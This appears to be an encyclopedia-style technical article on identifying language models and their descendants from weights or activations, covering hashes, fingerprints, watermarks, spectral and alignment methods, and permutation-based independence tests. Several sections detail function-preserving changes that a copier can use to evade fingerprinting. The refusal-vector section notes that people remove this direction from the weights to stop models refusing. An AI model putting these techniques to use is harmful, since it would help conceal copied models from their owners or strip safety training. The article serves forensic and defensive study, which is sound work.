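# Identifying a neural network from its weights or outputs

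## What it means to identify a model

Model identification means determining which neural network someone is running, or which earlier network it came from, by examining the network rather than relying on its name. Neural networks are stored as files, which people can easily copy, alter and rename. A developer may want to know whether a competitor's product is a modified copy of its own model. Buyers also have reason to check a model's origin. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reported research by the network company Cisco showing that a country-of-origin label can obscure the upstream models a product depends on and the behaviours and security risks it inherits from them.

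A network computes its outputs from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Training usually begins with random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. In a language model the output is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is then a product, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, set out:

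p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each step the network turns the preceding text into a list of internal values, h. A final layer computes Softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are weights and the softmax function rescales the scores Wh + b into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. The software then picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

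Developers usually modify popular models. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32, which saves memory and time. Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them position by position. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", without needing the teacher's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measured how common such changes are on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized models for 4%. Models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes accounted for 7%.

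*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree, rooted in IBM's Granite 3.1, has 146 derivatives over five generations. The links come from tags and documentation attached to each model, so the trees show only declared ancestry. An uploader who wants to hide where a model came from can leave the tag out.

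The best-known such dispute arose in 2024 over Llama3-V, a model for images and text released by a team that included two Stanford students. On Hugging Face, the user pzc163, in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, accused the team of taking the code and structure of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The MiniCPM developers replied in the same thread that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly under MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed. They also tested both models on 1,000 images of ancient characters written on bamboo, which they had scanned and annotated but never published. The two models' predictions matched exactly on 87% of the images. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, and 182 of the errors were common to both. Some resemblance was to be expected because both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, but other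 pairs of Llama 3-based models in the test had no matching predictions. According to SCMP's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, the students apologised and conceded that "our architecture is very similar". An architecture is the layout of a network, which anyone can reproduce. The bamboo test is stronger evidence because it concerns what the weights had learned from data that outsiders did not have.

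### What a file hash can prove

Comparing cryptographic hashes is a simple and nearly conclusive way to identify an unmodified copy. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that uses these hashes. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model package (weights, configuration, tokenizer) and digitally signs the list. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the package came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since.

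The hash test fails after any change to the model file. Suppose a model has seven billion 16-bit weights, or 112 billion bits in all, and the lowest-order bit of a single weight is flipped. No user would notice, but about half of the hash's 256 bits change, with no usable pattern, and the new hash is no more similar to the old one than an unrelated file's hash would be. Cryptographers design hash functions to behave this way. Fine-tuning a model, quantizing it, or saving the same weights in another file format therefore produces a hash that can't be matched to the original. A copier can also change the hash by reordering the network's hidden units together with their connections. This function-preserving change leaves every output the same, apart from rounding.

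Someone who copies a model can sign the copy with their own key, and the signature will be valid. The signature shows who published the package, but the publisher may not have trained the model.

### Five relations that two models can have

An identifier that survives modification has to tolerate some differences between models and not others. Which ones depends on the relation it is supposed to prove, and there are at least five candidates:

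- Same file: the two are identical bit for bit.
- Same behaviour: they give the same output probabilities for every input.
- Shared descent: one model's weights come from the other's by modification, or both come from a common ancestor.
- Shared starting point: training began from the same random weights.
- Distillation: one model trained on the other's outputs.

Identical model files behave identically if the same software runs them. A model normally shares a starting point with its ancestor, because its weights were derived from the ancestor's. But a shared starting point does not imply shared descent. A laboratory can train two models from the same random weights on different data, and then neither contains anything that the other learned. Heavy fine-tuning can change a descendant's answers a great deal, and distillation can make models answer similarly even when their weights have nothing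 in common, so neither shared descent nor similar behaviour implies the other.

Three ordinary cases show how much depends on the choice.

| Relation to the original | Quantized copy | Merge of two parents | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | No | No | No |
| Same behaviour | Nearly | No, as a rule | Partly, by imitation |
| Shared descent | Yes | Yes, with each parent | Only if the student began as a copy |
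| Shared starting point | Yes | Yes, with each parent | Only if both began from the same random weights |
| Distillation | No | Only if a parent was distilled | Yes |

In a licence dispute, a quantized copy is plainly the owner's model, but a customer may see it differently. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied relays, which are services that pass a customer's queries to a model and can silently send part of a conversation to a cheaper one. If a customer pays for the full-precision model and gets answers from a compressed version, proving that the compressed version was derived from the original doesn't resolve their complaint.

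Merging complicates the idea that a model has a single origin. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis because a model with two parents does not fit in a tree. In a simple merge, each weight equals α times the first parent's weight plus (1 − α) times the second's, where α can be anything from 0 to 1. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count a model as derived from another if it inherits a "substantial portion" of the learned parameters. Both parents presumably qualify at α = 0.5, but the definition gives no threshold, so it is hard to say whether the first parent still qualifies at α = 0.02.

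That definition also seems to exclude a distilled student, which need not inherit any parameters. Yet LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, lists distillation among the modifications that produce a derivative. Two methods that compare weights directly separated the benchmark's distilled models perfectly from unrelated ones, which would be very surprising if the students had started from random weights. More likely, they began as copies of the source model and were then trained on another teacher's outputs. For example, the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B descend from Alibaba's Qwen, while its training text came from DeepSeek-R1. It is derived from both models, but in different senses, and each claim rests on different evidence.

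The difference matters in disputes over copying, because showing that two models answer alike does not show that anyone copied weights. The US government has accused Chinese firms of distillation "at an industrial scale" (iTnews, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). Whether that amounts to theft is unsettled. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) asks whether it might be mere learning if copyright does not protect a model's outputs.

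### Fingerprints, watermarks and access

A model identifier is any value computed from a model's weights or outputs and used to recognise that model or its descendants. A fingerprint is an identifier made of properties the model already has. A watermark is a signal that the owner adds to the model's weights or behaviour to detect later. One common form is the planted key, a secret query paired with an unusual response that the owner trains into the model. If a model has already been released without a watermark, only fingerprints can help identify it.

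Researchers do not use these words consistently. Xu and colleagues call everything a fingerprint and distinguish "intrinsic" from "invasive" ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, found the same mechanism, a trained-in response to a trigger, called "instructional fingerprinting" in one place and "backdoor watermarking" in another. Like Shao and colleagues, they use the narrower meanings given here.

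To fingerprint a model, the verifier first extracts a fingerprint from the source model and stores it as a reference. Later, the verifier measures the suspect model in the same way and checks whether the result is similar enough to the reference. An exact match is usually too much to expect because fine-tuning changes the measurement slightly, and deriving an exact string from such noisy measurements requires extra cryptography. Liu and colleagues therefore describe conclusions drawn from similarity as generally probabilistic, unlike a cryptographic guarantee.

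What a verifier can measure depends on its access to the model. With white-box access, it can read the weights, as anyone can with a downloadable model. With black-box access, it can only send queries and read the answers, as is normal for outsiders using a commercial service. Shao and colleagues tested eight methods, setting each one's threshold so that 1% of unrelated pairs would match. The two methods that compare weights directly detected 94% and 99% of true derivatives, while the four black-box methods detected between 23% and 36%.

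### The properties wanted

An identifier should be distinctive, so that unrelated models do not match, and stable, so that descendants still match after changes such as fine-tuning and quantization. These goals conflict, because a verifier who loosens the threshold to catch heavily modified descendants also matches more unrelated models. An identifier should also be harmless, meaning that it does not degrade the model's performance. Fingerprints are automatically harmless, but the designer of a watermark has to demonstrate that it is.

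Resistance to removal is a stricter requirement than stability. Liu and colleagues distinguish adversarial changes, which people make to defeat the identifier, from benign changes made for other reasons. A fingerprint that depends on the order of the hidden units might survive any amount of benign fine-tuning but fail if someone deliberately reorders those units.

Resistance to forgery gets the least attention of these properties. It means that nobody can make an unrelated model match, or create a record afterward that falsely proves ownership of someone else's model. Neither the four design objectives of Shao and colleagues nor the five characteristics listed by Xu and colleagues include it by name, although Liu and colleagues do count forging among the attacks. Without this resistance, an identifier probably couldn't settle an ownership dispute, because the accused party could forge a rival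 claim.

### False matches in a large library

A false match is a test result that wrongly indicates two models are related. Even at a low false-match rate, false matches can outnumber real ones in a large search. Suppose an owner searches a library of 2 million models, 20 of which are true descendants, using a test with a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000. The search will produce about 200 false matches, so even if the test catches all 20 descendants, only about 9% of the matches will be real. The rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for real matches to equal false ones. At the 1% rate from the comparison above, the same search would produce about 20,000 false matches.

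Hugging Face has a library of that size: its *Models* page has listed 3,192,960 models. The number of true descendants matters just as much as the size of the library. More than 170,000 models are built on Qwen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). If the same hypothetical test looked for Qwen's descendants across all 3.19 million models, it would give about 300 false matches and up to 170,000 real ones, so nearly every match would be correct.

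A match also supports a stronger conclusion when there is already reason to suspect a particular model. If a test catches nearly all descendants and has a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, a match multiplies the odds of a relation by about 10,000. In the library search, the odds for any one model start at roughly 1 to 100,000, so a match raises them to about 1 to 10. If other evidence, such as copied code, has already made the odds even, the same match raises them to about 10,000 to 1.

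All of this assumes that someone has measured the false-match rate, which takes more data than most evaluations have. LeaFBench contains 1,937 pairs of models, including related ones, so the smallest non-zero rate it can measure is above 1 in 2,000. Finding no false matches is only weak evidence that the true rate is lower. If the true rate is f, the chance of finding none in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1 in 10,000, that chance drops below 5% only after about 30,000 unrelated pairs. The pairs in LeaFBench are also not independent, since they combine the same 13 source models with the same 149 suspects.

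## Properties of the weights that survive later training

The simplest fingerprint of a model is the direction of its weights. A verifier lists the weights of both models in the same order, treats each list as one long vector, and computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, used it to compare Meta's LLaMA-7B with fourteen models of the same size, ten of them descendants and four of them products of separate training runs. These are eight of the results:

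| Model | Origin | Cosine with LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on instructions | 99.91% |
| Vicuna | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 99.80% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | LLaMA-7B, further pretraining in Chinese | 99.68% |
| Chinese-Alpaca | LLaMA-7B, further pretraining in Chinese, then fine-tuning | 99.52% |
| LLaMA-2 | Separate training | 1.51% |
| OpenLLaMA | Separate training | 1.16% |
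| Baichuan | Separate training | 0.83% |
| InternLM | Separate training | 0.28% |

No descendant's vector had a cosine similarity to the original below 99.52%. At that similarity, the part of the change perpendicular to the original vector is about a tenth as long as the vector itself. Fine-tuning moves the weights so little because it comes late in training. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small model from scratch and compared versions saved 50,000 steps apart, the cosine similarity between consecutive versions rose from 56% early in training to 94% at the end.

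The low scores of the separately trained models are still hundreds of times higher than chance, since two random directions in seven billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√7,000,000,000, or 0.001%. Such models evidently resemble each other slightly, so a verifier has to set the threshold by comparing real unrelated models, not by assuming random weights.

### Training a copy away from its parent

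Someone who copies a model might train the copy to lower the cosine similarity between its weights and the original's. To test this, Zeng and colleagues repeated Alpaca's fine-tuning from LLaMA-7B with an added penalty equal to the absolute value of that cosine.

Zeng and colleagues tested Alpaca on eight benchmarks, where it averaged 62.5%. When the penalty lowered the cosine to 97%, the average fell to 40.3%. At 87% it was 33.4%, about the 34% expected from random guessing, so the model had lost essentially all its ability on these tests. They concluded that a model can hardly keep its parent's abilities without keeping a high cosine.

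Later measurements show that this conclusion does not hold in general. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of only 0.51 between Llama-2-7B and Llemma, a working mathematics model that descends from it through long further training. The penalty experiment shows that forcing the weights away from their original values during a short fine-tuning run ruins a model, but with enough data and computing time, a descendant's weights can move much further and the model can still work.

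### Changes that leave every output the same

A copier can also lower the cosine without any training, by taking advantage of how the model uses its weights. Most language models are transformers. A transformer stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding, and passes the vectors of a text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from.

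For a token's vector x, the feed-forward step computes σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The numbers that σ produces are the hidden units. To reorder them, a copier picks a permutation matrix P, which shuffles the entries of a vector, and replaces W₁ with W₁P, b₁ with b₁P and W₂ with PᵀW₂. The shuffle passes through σ, and PPᵀ is the identity matrix, so the output stays the same:

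σ(xW₁P + b₁P)PᵀW₂ + b₂ = σ(xW₁ + b₁)PPᵀW₂ + b₂ = σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

LLaMA-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each layer. The number of ways to order them, for one layer alone, has more than 39,000 digits.

Attention allows a different change. Each vector x gives a query xW_Q and a key xW_K, and the attention score of token i for token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. Before that division, the score is xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ, so the two matrices matter only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. A copier can take any invertible matrix C, multiply the query matrix by C, and multiply the key matrix by the transposed inverse C⁻ᵀ:

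(W_QC)(W_KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QCC⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ

As a 2-by-2 example, let C = [1 −3; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. Its inverse is [1 3; 0 1], and the transpose of the inverse is [1 0; 3 1].

| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | [1 2; 0 1] | [1 −1; 0 1] |
| Key matrix | [1 0; 1 1] | [1 0; 4 1] |
| Query matrix times transposed key matrix | [1 3; 0 1] | [1 3; 0 1] |

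Every attention score stays the same, but the old and new query matrices, flattened into vectors, are perpendicular because their dot product is 1·1 + 2·(−1) + 0·0 + 1·1 = 0.

Rotary position encoding, which LLaMA and many later models use, limits the choice of C. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on W_QRW_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. The scores stay the same only if CRC⁻¹ equals R at every distance, which is not true for the C in the example.

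*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a copier can still rotate each pair by a fixed angle, as long as the query and key matrices get the same rotation. The copier can also stretch a pair in the queries by some factor and shrink the same pair in the keys by that factor. In LLaMA-7B, each attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel) has queries 128 numbers long. Rotary encoding reduces what the copier can choose per head from 16,384 entries in C to 128 numbers, an angle and a factor for each of 64 pairs.

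That is still enough to reduce the cosine similarity to zero. If the copier rotates every pair by 90 degrees, each pair (u, v) becomes (−v, u). Since u·(−v) + v·u = 0, the new query and key matrices are perpendicular to the old ones. The attention step also has a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, which determine what information moves between tokens. Rotary encoding does not affect these, so any invertible C works for them.

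A copier can also reorder the dimensions of the embeddings without changing what the model computes, as long as they reorder every other matrix to match. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with a reordered copy of itself and got a cosine similarity of 0.39, lower than Llemma's.

### Products in which the changes cancel

HuRef deals with these changes by comparing products of matrices. For a given layer, Zeng and colleagues define three:

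- M_a = X̂W_QW_KᵀX̂ᵀ
- M_b = X̂W_VW_OX̂ᵀ
- M_f = X̂W₁W₂X̂ᵀ

Each row of X̂ is the embedding of one token from a chosen set. Ignoring normalisation and position, the entry of M_a in row i and column j is what the attention score from token i to token j would be if their embeddings reached the layer unchanged.

Now suppose a copier combines all the changes: P reorders the embedding dimensions, C changes the query and key matrices, C₂ changes the value and output matrices, and P₂ reorders the hidden units. The copy's products are:

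- M_a: (X̂P)(PᵀW_QC)(C⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀX̂ᵀ) = X̂W_QW_KᵀX̂ᵀ
- M_b: (X̂P)(PᵀW_VC₂)(C₂⁻¹W_OP)(PᵀX̂ᵀ) = X̂W_VW_OX̂ᵀ
- M_f: (X̂P)(PᵀW₁P₂)(P₂ᵀW₂P)(PᵀX̂ᵀ) = X̂W₁W₂X̂ᵀ

Each added matrix meets its inverse and disappears.

Zeng and colleagues build X̂ from the 4,096 rarest tokens that occur in a large reference text. Rare tokens seldom come up in later training, so their embeddings change least. Requiring that the tokens occur in the text usually excludes any that a later developer added to the vocabulary. The method uses the last two layers, which gives six matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 whatever the size of the model, and the fingerprint score is the cosine between the two models' sets of matrices. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret can publish an image computed from these matrices, with a cryptographic proof that it was computed honestly.

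Zeng and colleagues tested the score on 51 descendants of 18 base models, and the true base scored highest in every case. They also compared 28 separately trained models with one another. The average score was 0.38%, but Meta's OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B scored 46%. The lowest score between LLaMA-7B and any of its descendants was 83%, so a threshold could still separate descendants from separately trained models in this test.

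Longer training can make related models hard to distinguish from unrelated ones. In *AWM*, a later paper with the same first author as HuRef, Zeng and colleagues applied the method to ten models that developers had made by continuing to pretrain a base model on 500 billion to 5.5 trillion tokens. At a 1% false-match rate, HuRef matched five of the ten to their base models. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on the most tokens, scored only 0.57 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs.

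HuRef also omits at least one change that preserves both the architecture and the outputs, although Zeng and colleagues write that their list covers every such change. Before each attention or feed-forward step, a model like LLaMA normalises the token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. A copier can divide the scale for entry i by any nonzero number tᵢ and multiply row i of the matrices that follow by tᵢ. The outputs stay the same, but the tᵢ do not cancel in M_a, M_b or M_f. The verifier can easily fix this by multiplying the learned scales into the matrices of both models before computing the products.

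### Singular values and spectra

Another approach drops the embeddings and keeps only numbers that reordering can't affect. GhostSpec, by Wang and colleagues, computes the singular values of the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space along different perpendicular directions. The matrix C cancels inside each product, as in HuRef. Reordering the embedding dimensions changes the directions but not the singular values.

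For each layer, GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between the two models' values. If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment algorithm pairs layers in order, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total difference plus a penalty for each skipped layer.

This lets GhostSpec compare models that a plain cosine can't. Sheared-LLaMA, for example, is a pruned version of Llama-2-7B with smaller matrices. Its two sizes scored 0.89 and 0.90 against the parent, and the highest score in the test was about 0.98. Across 55 pairs of models based on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of true descendants found, and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on these same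 pairs, so F1 would probably be somewhat lower on new pairs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, reduce each matrix to a single number. For a weight matrix W, they compute the n eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values, and sort them from smallest to largest as λ₁, …, λₙ. They then estimate how quickly the large eigenvalues thin out:

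α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ), with i running from 1 to k and k = n/2

The formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying the matrix by a constant, reordering it or rotating it has no effect. A standard transformer has seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, so the signature of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, is 224 numbers. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues rank the layers by α for each kind of matrix and average the seven rank correlations.

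In a test on 128 descendants of eight base models, the signature identified the right base for 126 (98.44%). This was a forced choice, so a model descended from none of the eight would still have been assigned to one of them. Such a choice is easier than deciding whether two models are related at all.

Similarity scores can be higher for unrelated models than for a model and its descendant. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92, while Llama-2-7B and a copy of it with 30% of the weights pruned scored 0.89. No threshold would therefore accept the pruned copy and reject the unrelated model. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whose relationship is disputed, scored 0.91, also below the unrelated LLaMA models. In the same tests, GhostSpec gave the two LLaMA models 0.94 but gave Llama-2-7B and its true descendant Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B only 0.80.

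Such false matches are to be expected when a comparison discards directions. The matrices [2 0; 0 1] and [1 0; 0 2] have the same singular values, although they stretch different directions. Two models with similar architectures and training recipes may well have similar singular values even if their weights have nothing else in common.

The two spectral methods also do not cover some function-preserving changes. Moving the learned scales into the neighbouring matrices alters the spectra, although the repair described for HuRef works here too. Zhang and colleagues analyse each matrix on its own, so a copier can also alter their signature by multiplying W_V by a matrix C₂ that stretches some directions more than others, which changes the eigenvalue ratios of W_V. GhostSpec avoids this by using the product W_VW_O.

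### Aligning the models before comparing them

AWM keeps the directions and tries to undo the copier's changes. It starts with the embedding table, which has one row per token and one column per dimension. If a copier has reordered the dimensions, the copy's table has the original's columns in a different order, possibly with some signs flipped. Zeng and colleagues compute the cosine between every column of one table and every column of the other, using the tokens that both vocabularies share. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching, then recovers the order, and the signs of the matched cosines show which columns were flipped. About 100 shared tokens are enough to recover both the order and the signs.

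AWM applies the recovered order and signs to the query and key matrices and compares these layer by layer. Each pair of numbers in the queries might still have been rotated, so a plain cosine won't do. AWM uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two matrices through the dot products between their rows. For a matrix Y, those dot products are the entries of YYᵀ, and a rotation U leaves them unchanged:

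(YU)(YU)ᵀ = YUUᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ

CKA centres the two tables of dot products and measures how similar they are, much as a correlation does. AWM uses a version of CKA that corrects a bias in small samples.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, extension to images or sound, and "upcycling", which turns a model into a larger one made of several expert networks. They also tested 90 unrelated pairs, formed by comparing ten separately trained models of about 7 billion parameters with one another and doing the same with ten of about 13 billion. Every related pair scored further from the unrelated average than any unrelated pair did. The highest unrelated score was 1.5%, and LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, which the spectral methods confuse, scored 0.8%. The score for Qwen2.5-Coder, which HuRef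 could not distinguish from an unrelated model, was 135 standard deviations from the unrelated average. The closest related score, for a 1-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3, was 12 standard deviations away.

These are the best published results among the weight comparisons described here, but they come from models that developers had changed for ordinary reasons. Someone trying to hide a copy can get around the alignment in two ways. One is to scale up some pairs of numbers in the queries and scale down the same pairs in the keys. CKA ignores rotation and overall scaling, but scaling some pairs more than others changes the dot products it compares.

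The other problem is more serious. In *AWM*, Zeng and colleagues argue that normalisation generally allows only reordering, sign flips and overall scaling of the embeddings, and AWM's matching step searches only for these. Their argument assumes that the learned scales stay in the normalisation step, but a copier can multiply them into the matrices that follow. Normalisation then only divides each vector by its size, which rotation does not change. The copier can therefore rotate every token's vector by any orthogonal matrix U and undo the rotation inside each layer. The columns of the copy's embeddings then need not resemble any of the original's, so the matching step has no corresponding columns to find.

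HuRef's products survive this change once the verifier has multiplied in the scales, because U cancels just as P does. GhostSpec's singular values also survive it. AWM is therefore more accurate after ordinary training, but the older products survive a wider range of deliberate changes.

### Removing what all trained models share

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) focuses on a similarity that training itself creates. In the feed-forward step, the product M = W₁W₂ maps a token's vector back to the same coordinates, so the diagonal entries of M show how each coordinate affects itself. In a trained network, the diagonal is unusually strong and mostly negative. Thakur and Khoury found this pattern in six families of language models. Because unrelated models share the pattern, it makes them look slightly alike.

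Their centred residual signature removes it. For a model whose token vectors have d entries, with tr(M) the sum of the diagonal entries of M and I the identity matrix, they compute

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

For example, if M is [1 3; 0 1], the average diagonal entry is 1, and subtracting it from each diagonal entry gives R = [0 3; 0 0]. The method then scales each layer's R to length 1, matches the layers of the two models, and averages the cosines between matched layers' R matrices. In a test with small language models, this centring cut the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

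Thakur and Khoury's two main test sets were 52 pairs of small networks trained on artificial tasks and 45 pairs of language models with the GPT-2 architecture and about 30 million parameters. In both, every descendant scored above every unrelated model, including after pruning and quantization. The unrelated models included students distilled from the original but trained from new random weights. These scored near zero, so the signature detects inherited weights rather than imitated behaviour. In a smaller test on public models, it correctly separated three descendants of Llama-2 from seven separately trained models with compatible architectures.

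The language models in the main test are tiny by current standards, and ten public models is a small sample. The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, which rules out many pruned models. Reordering the hidden units has no effect, because W₁PPᵀW₂ = W₁W₂. But reordering the embedding dimensions turns R into PᵀRP, which rearranges its entries and lowers the cosine. To handle this, a verifier would have to align the dimensions first, as AWM does, or multiply by embeddings on both sides, as HuRef does.

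### Fingerprints from internal activations

A verifier can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations (the values each layer computes) instead of their weights. This also requires white-box access, but the models don't need to have the same shape.

REEF, which Jie Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known early method of this kind. The verifier runs a fixed set of prompts through both models and records the activations as a table with one row per prompt. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) then measures whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. If a copier rotates the activation vectors or reorders their coordinates, the dot products between rows stay the same, so REEF doesn't need to align the two models first.

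REEF's weakness is that it can match unrelated models. In the *AWM* tests, Zeng and colleagues found that it gave unrelated pairs an average similarity of 42% for the smaller models and 47% for the larger ones, with some pairs above 95%. At a 1% false-match rate, it caught 30% of the 60 related pairs. The false matches probably occur because models trained on similar text learn to group similar prompts together, whoever trained them.

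Zhang and colleagues ran REEF with 300 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and found a similarity of 0.15 between LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B. The same pair scored 0.94 in the *AWM* tests. A difference that large probably comes from the setup, such as the choice of prompts, layer, or version of CKA. Anyone using REEF as evidence would need to make those choices before seeing the suspect model and measure the false-match rate with the same setup.

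Attention is another source of internal measurements. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) cites one such method, AttnDiff (Li et al., 2026). Attention scores have a clear advantage because function-preserving changes to the query and key matrices don't alter them. Two disguised copies therefore give the same scores on the same text, although the verifier may have to match up their attention heads if the copier has reordered them.

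Researchers have also proposed refusal vectors as fingerprints. A refusal vector is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones, so it captures how safety training has taught the model to tell them apart. Unlike attention scores, it changes when a copier reorders or rotates the token vectors, so the verifier has to correct for that. People also already remove this direction to stop models refusing requests. A common method is to edit the embeddings and every matrix that adds to the token vectors so that they contribute nothing along the refusal vector. A refusal vector measured again at the same layer then has a cosine of zero with the original.

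## When similarity proves descent

Unrelated models can get high similarity scores, as REEF's false matches show. A score is evidence of descent only if the verifier knows how often unrelated models score that high.

The false-match rate can be estimated by comparing many unrelated models and counting how often they match. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 this way takes about 30,000 unrelated pairs, which would require about 250 separately trained models even if pairs that share a model were treated as independent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, worked out how to calculate the rate from only the two models being compared.

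### Shuffling the hidden units

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, because each training run began from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues treat only those starting weights as random. Everything else, including the training data and their order, is part of a fixed procedure A that turns starting weights θ⁰ into trained weights A(θ⁰). Two models trained on the same data from different random weights therefore count as independent, as do a teacher and a student distilled from it into fresh random weights.

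The test exploits the fact that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Before training, the software draws every hidden unit's weights from the same distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely. Training preserves this symmetry. If someone had shuffled the starting weights by a permutation π and then trained the network, the result would have been the same trained network with its units shuffled:

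A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰))

The same training was therefore as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the finished model as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them with the original leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Suppose a verifier makes T shuffled copies of the first model and computes the similarity of each to the second model. If the models are independent, nothing connects the second model to the original order of the first model's units. The true score is then equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 scores, and the p-value follows from its rank:

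p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that score at least as high) / (T + 1)

Zhu and colleagues break ties at random, so with 99 shuffles, p for independent models is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Rejecting independence only when p = 0.01 therefore gives a false-match rate of exactly 1%, whichever similarity score is used and whatever the training data. This holds even if two laboratories train on the same text and their models develop similar hidden units, because the shuffled copies contain those units too, in other positions.

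In a small example, model A has five hidden units, each with one incoming weight. Model B descends from A and has weights 1.1, 3.9, 2.2, 6.8 and 5.1. Model C is unrelated to A and has weights 3, 6, 1, 2 and 5. The similarity measure is squared distance, where lower means more similar.

| Weights of A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2, 7, 5 (original order) | 0.11 | 34 |
| 2, 4, 1, 7, 5 (shuffled) | 2.31 | 30 |
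| 4, 1, 2, 7, 5 (shuffled) | 16.91 | 52 |
| 5, 7, 1, 2, 4 (shuffled) | 50.51 | 6 |

No other order brings A as close to B as the original does. If none of 99 random shuffles restores the original order, every shuffled copy is further from B, and p = (1 + 0)/100 = 0.01. For C, some shuffles are closer than the original and some are further. If 37 of the 99 are at least as close, p = (1 + 37)/100 = 0.38, which gives no reason to doubt independence. A random shuffle of five units restores the original order once in 120 tries on average, but this almost never happens with the thousands of hidden units in a real layer.

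The p-value is exact only if the random starting weights and the training procedure treat all hidden units alike. Common training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam do, because they apply the same rule to every unit. A procedure that set each unit's learning rate by its position would break this symmetry. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, preserves the symmetry only on average over its random choices, but Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover it.

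These conditions apply only to the model that the verifier shuffles. Developers who test suspects against their own model know how it was trained, so they don't need to trust anyone else's account. But a copier can evade the test by reordering the copy's hidden units. The p-value then looks like one from an unrelated pair, so the test misses the copy without producing a false positive.

### A p-value without the shuffles

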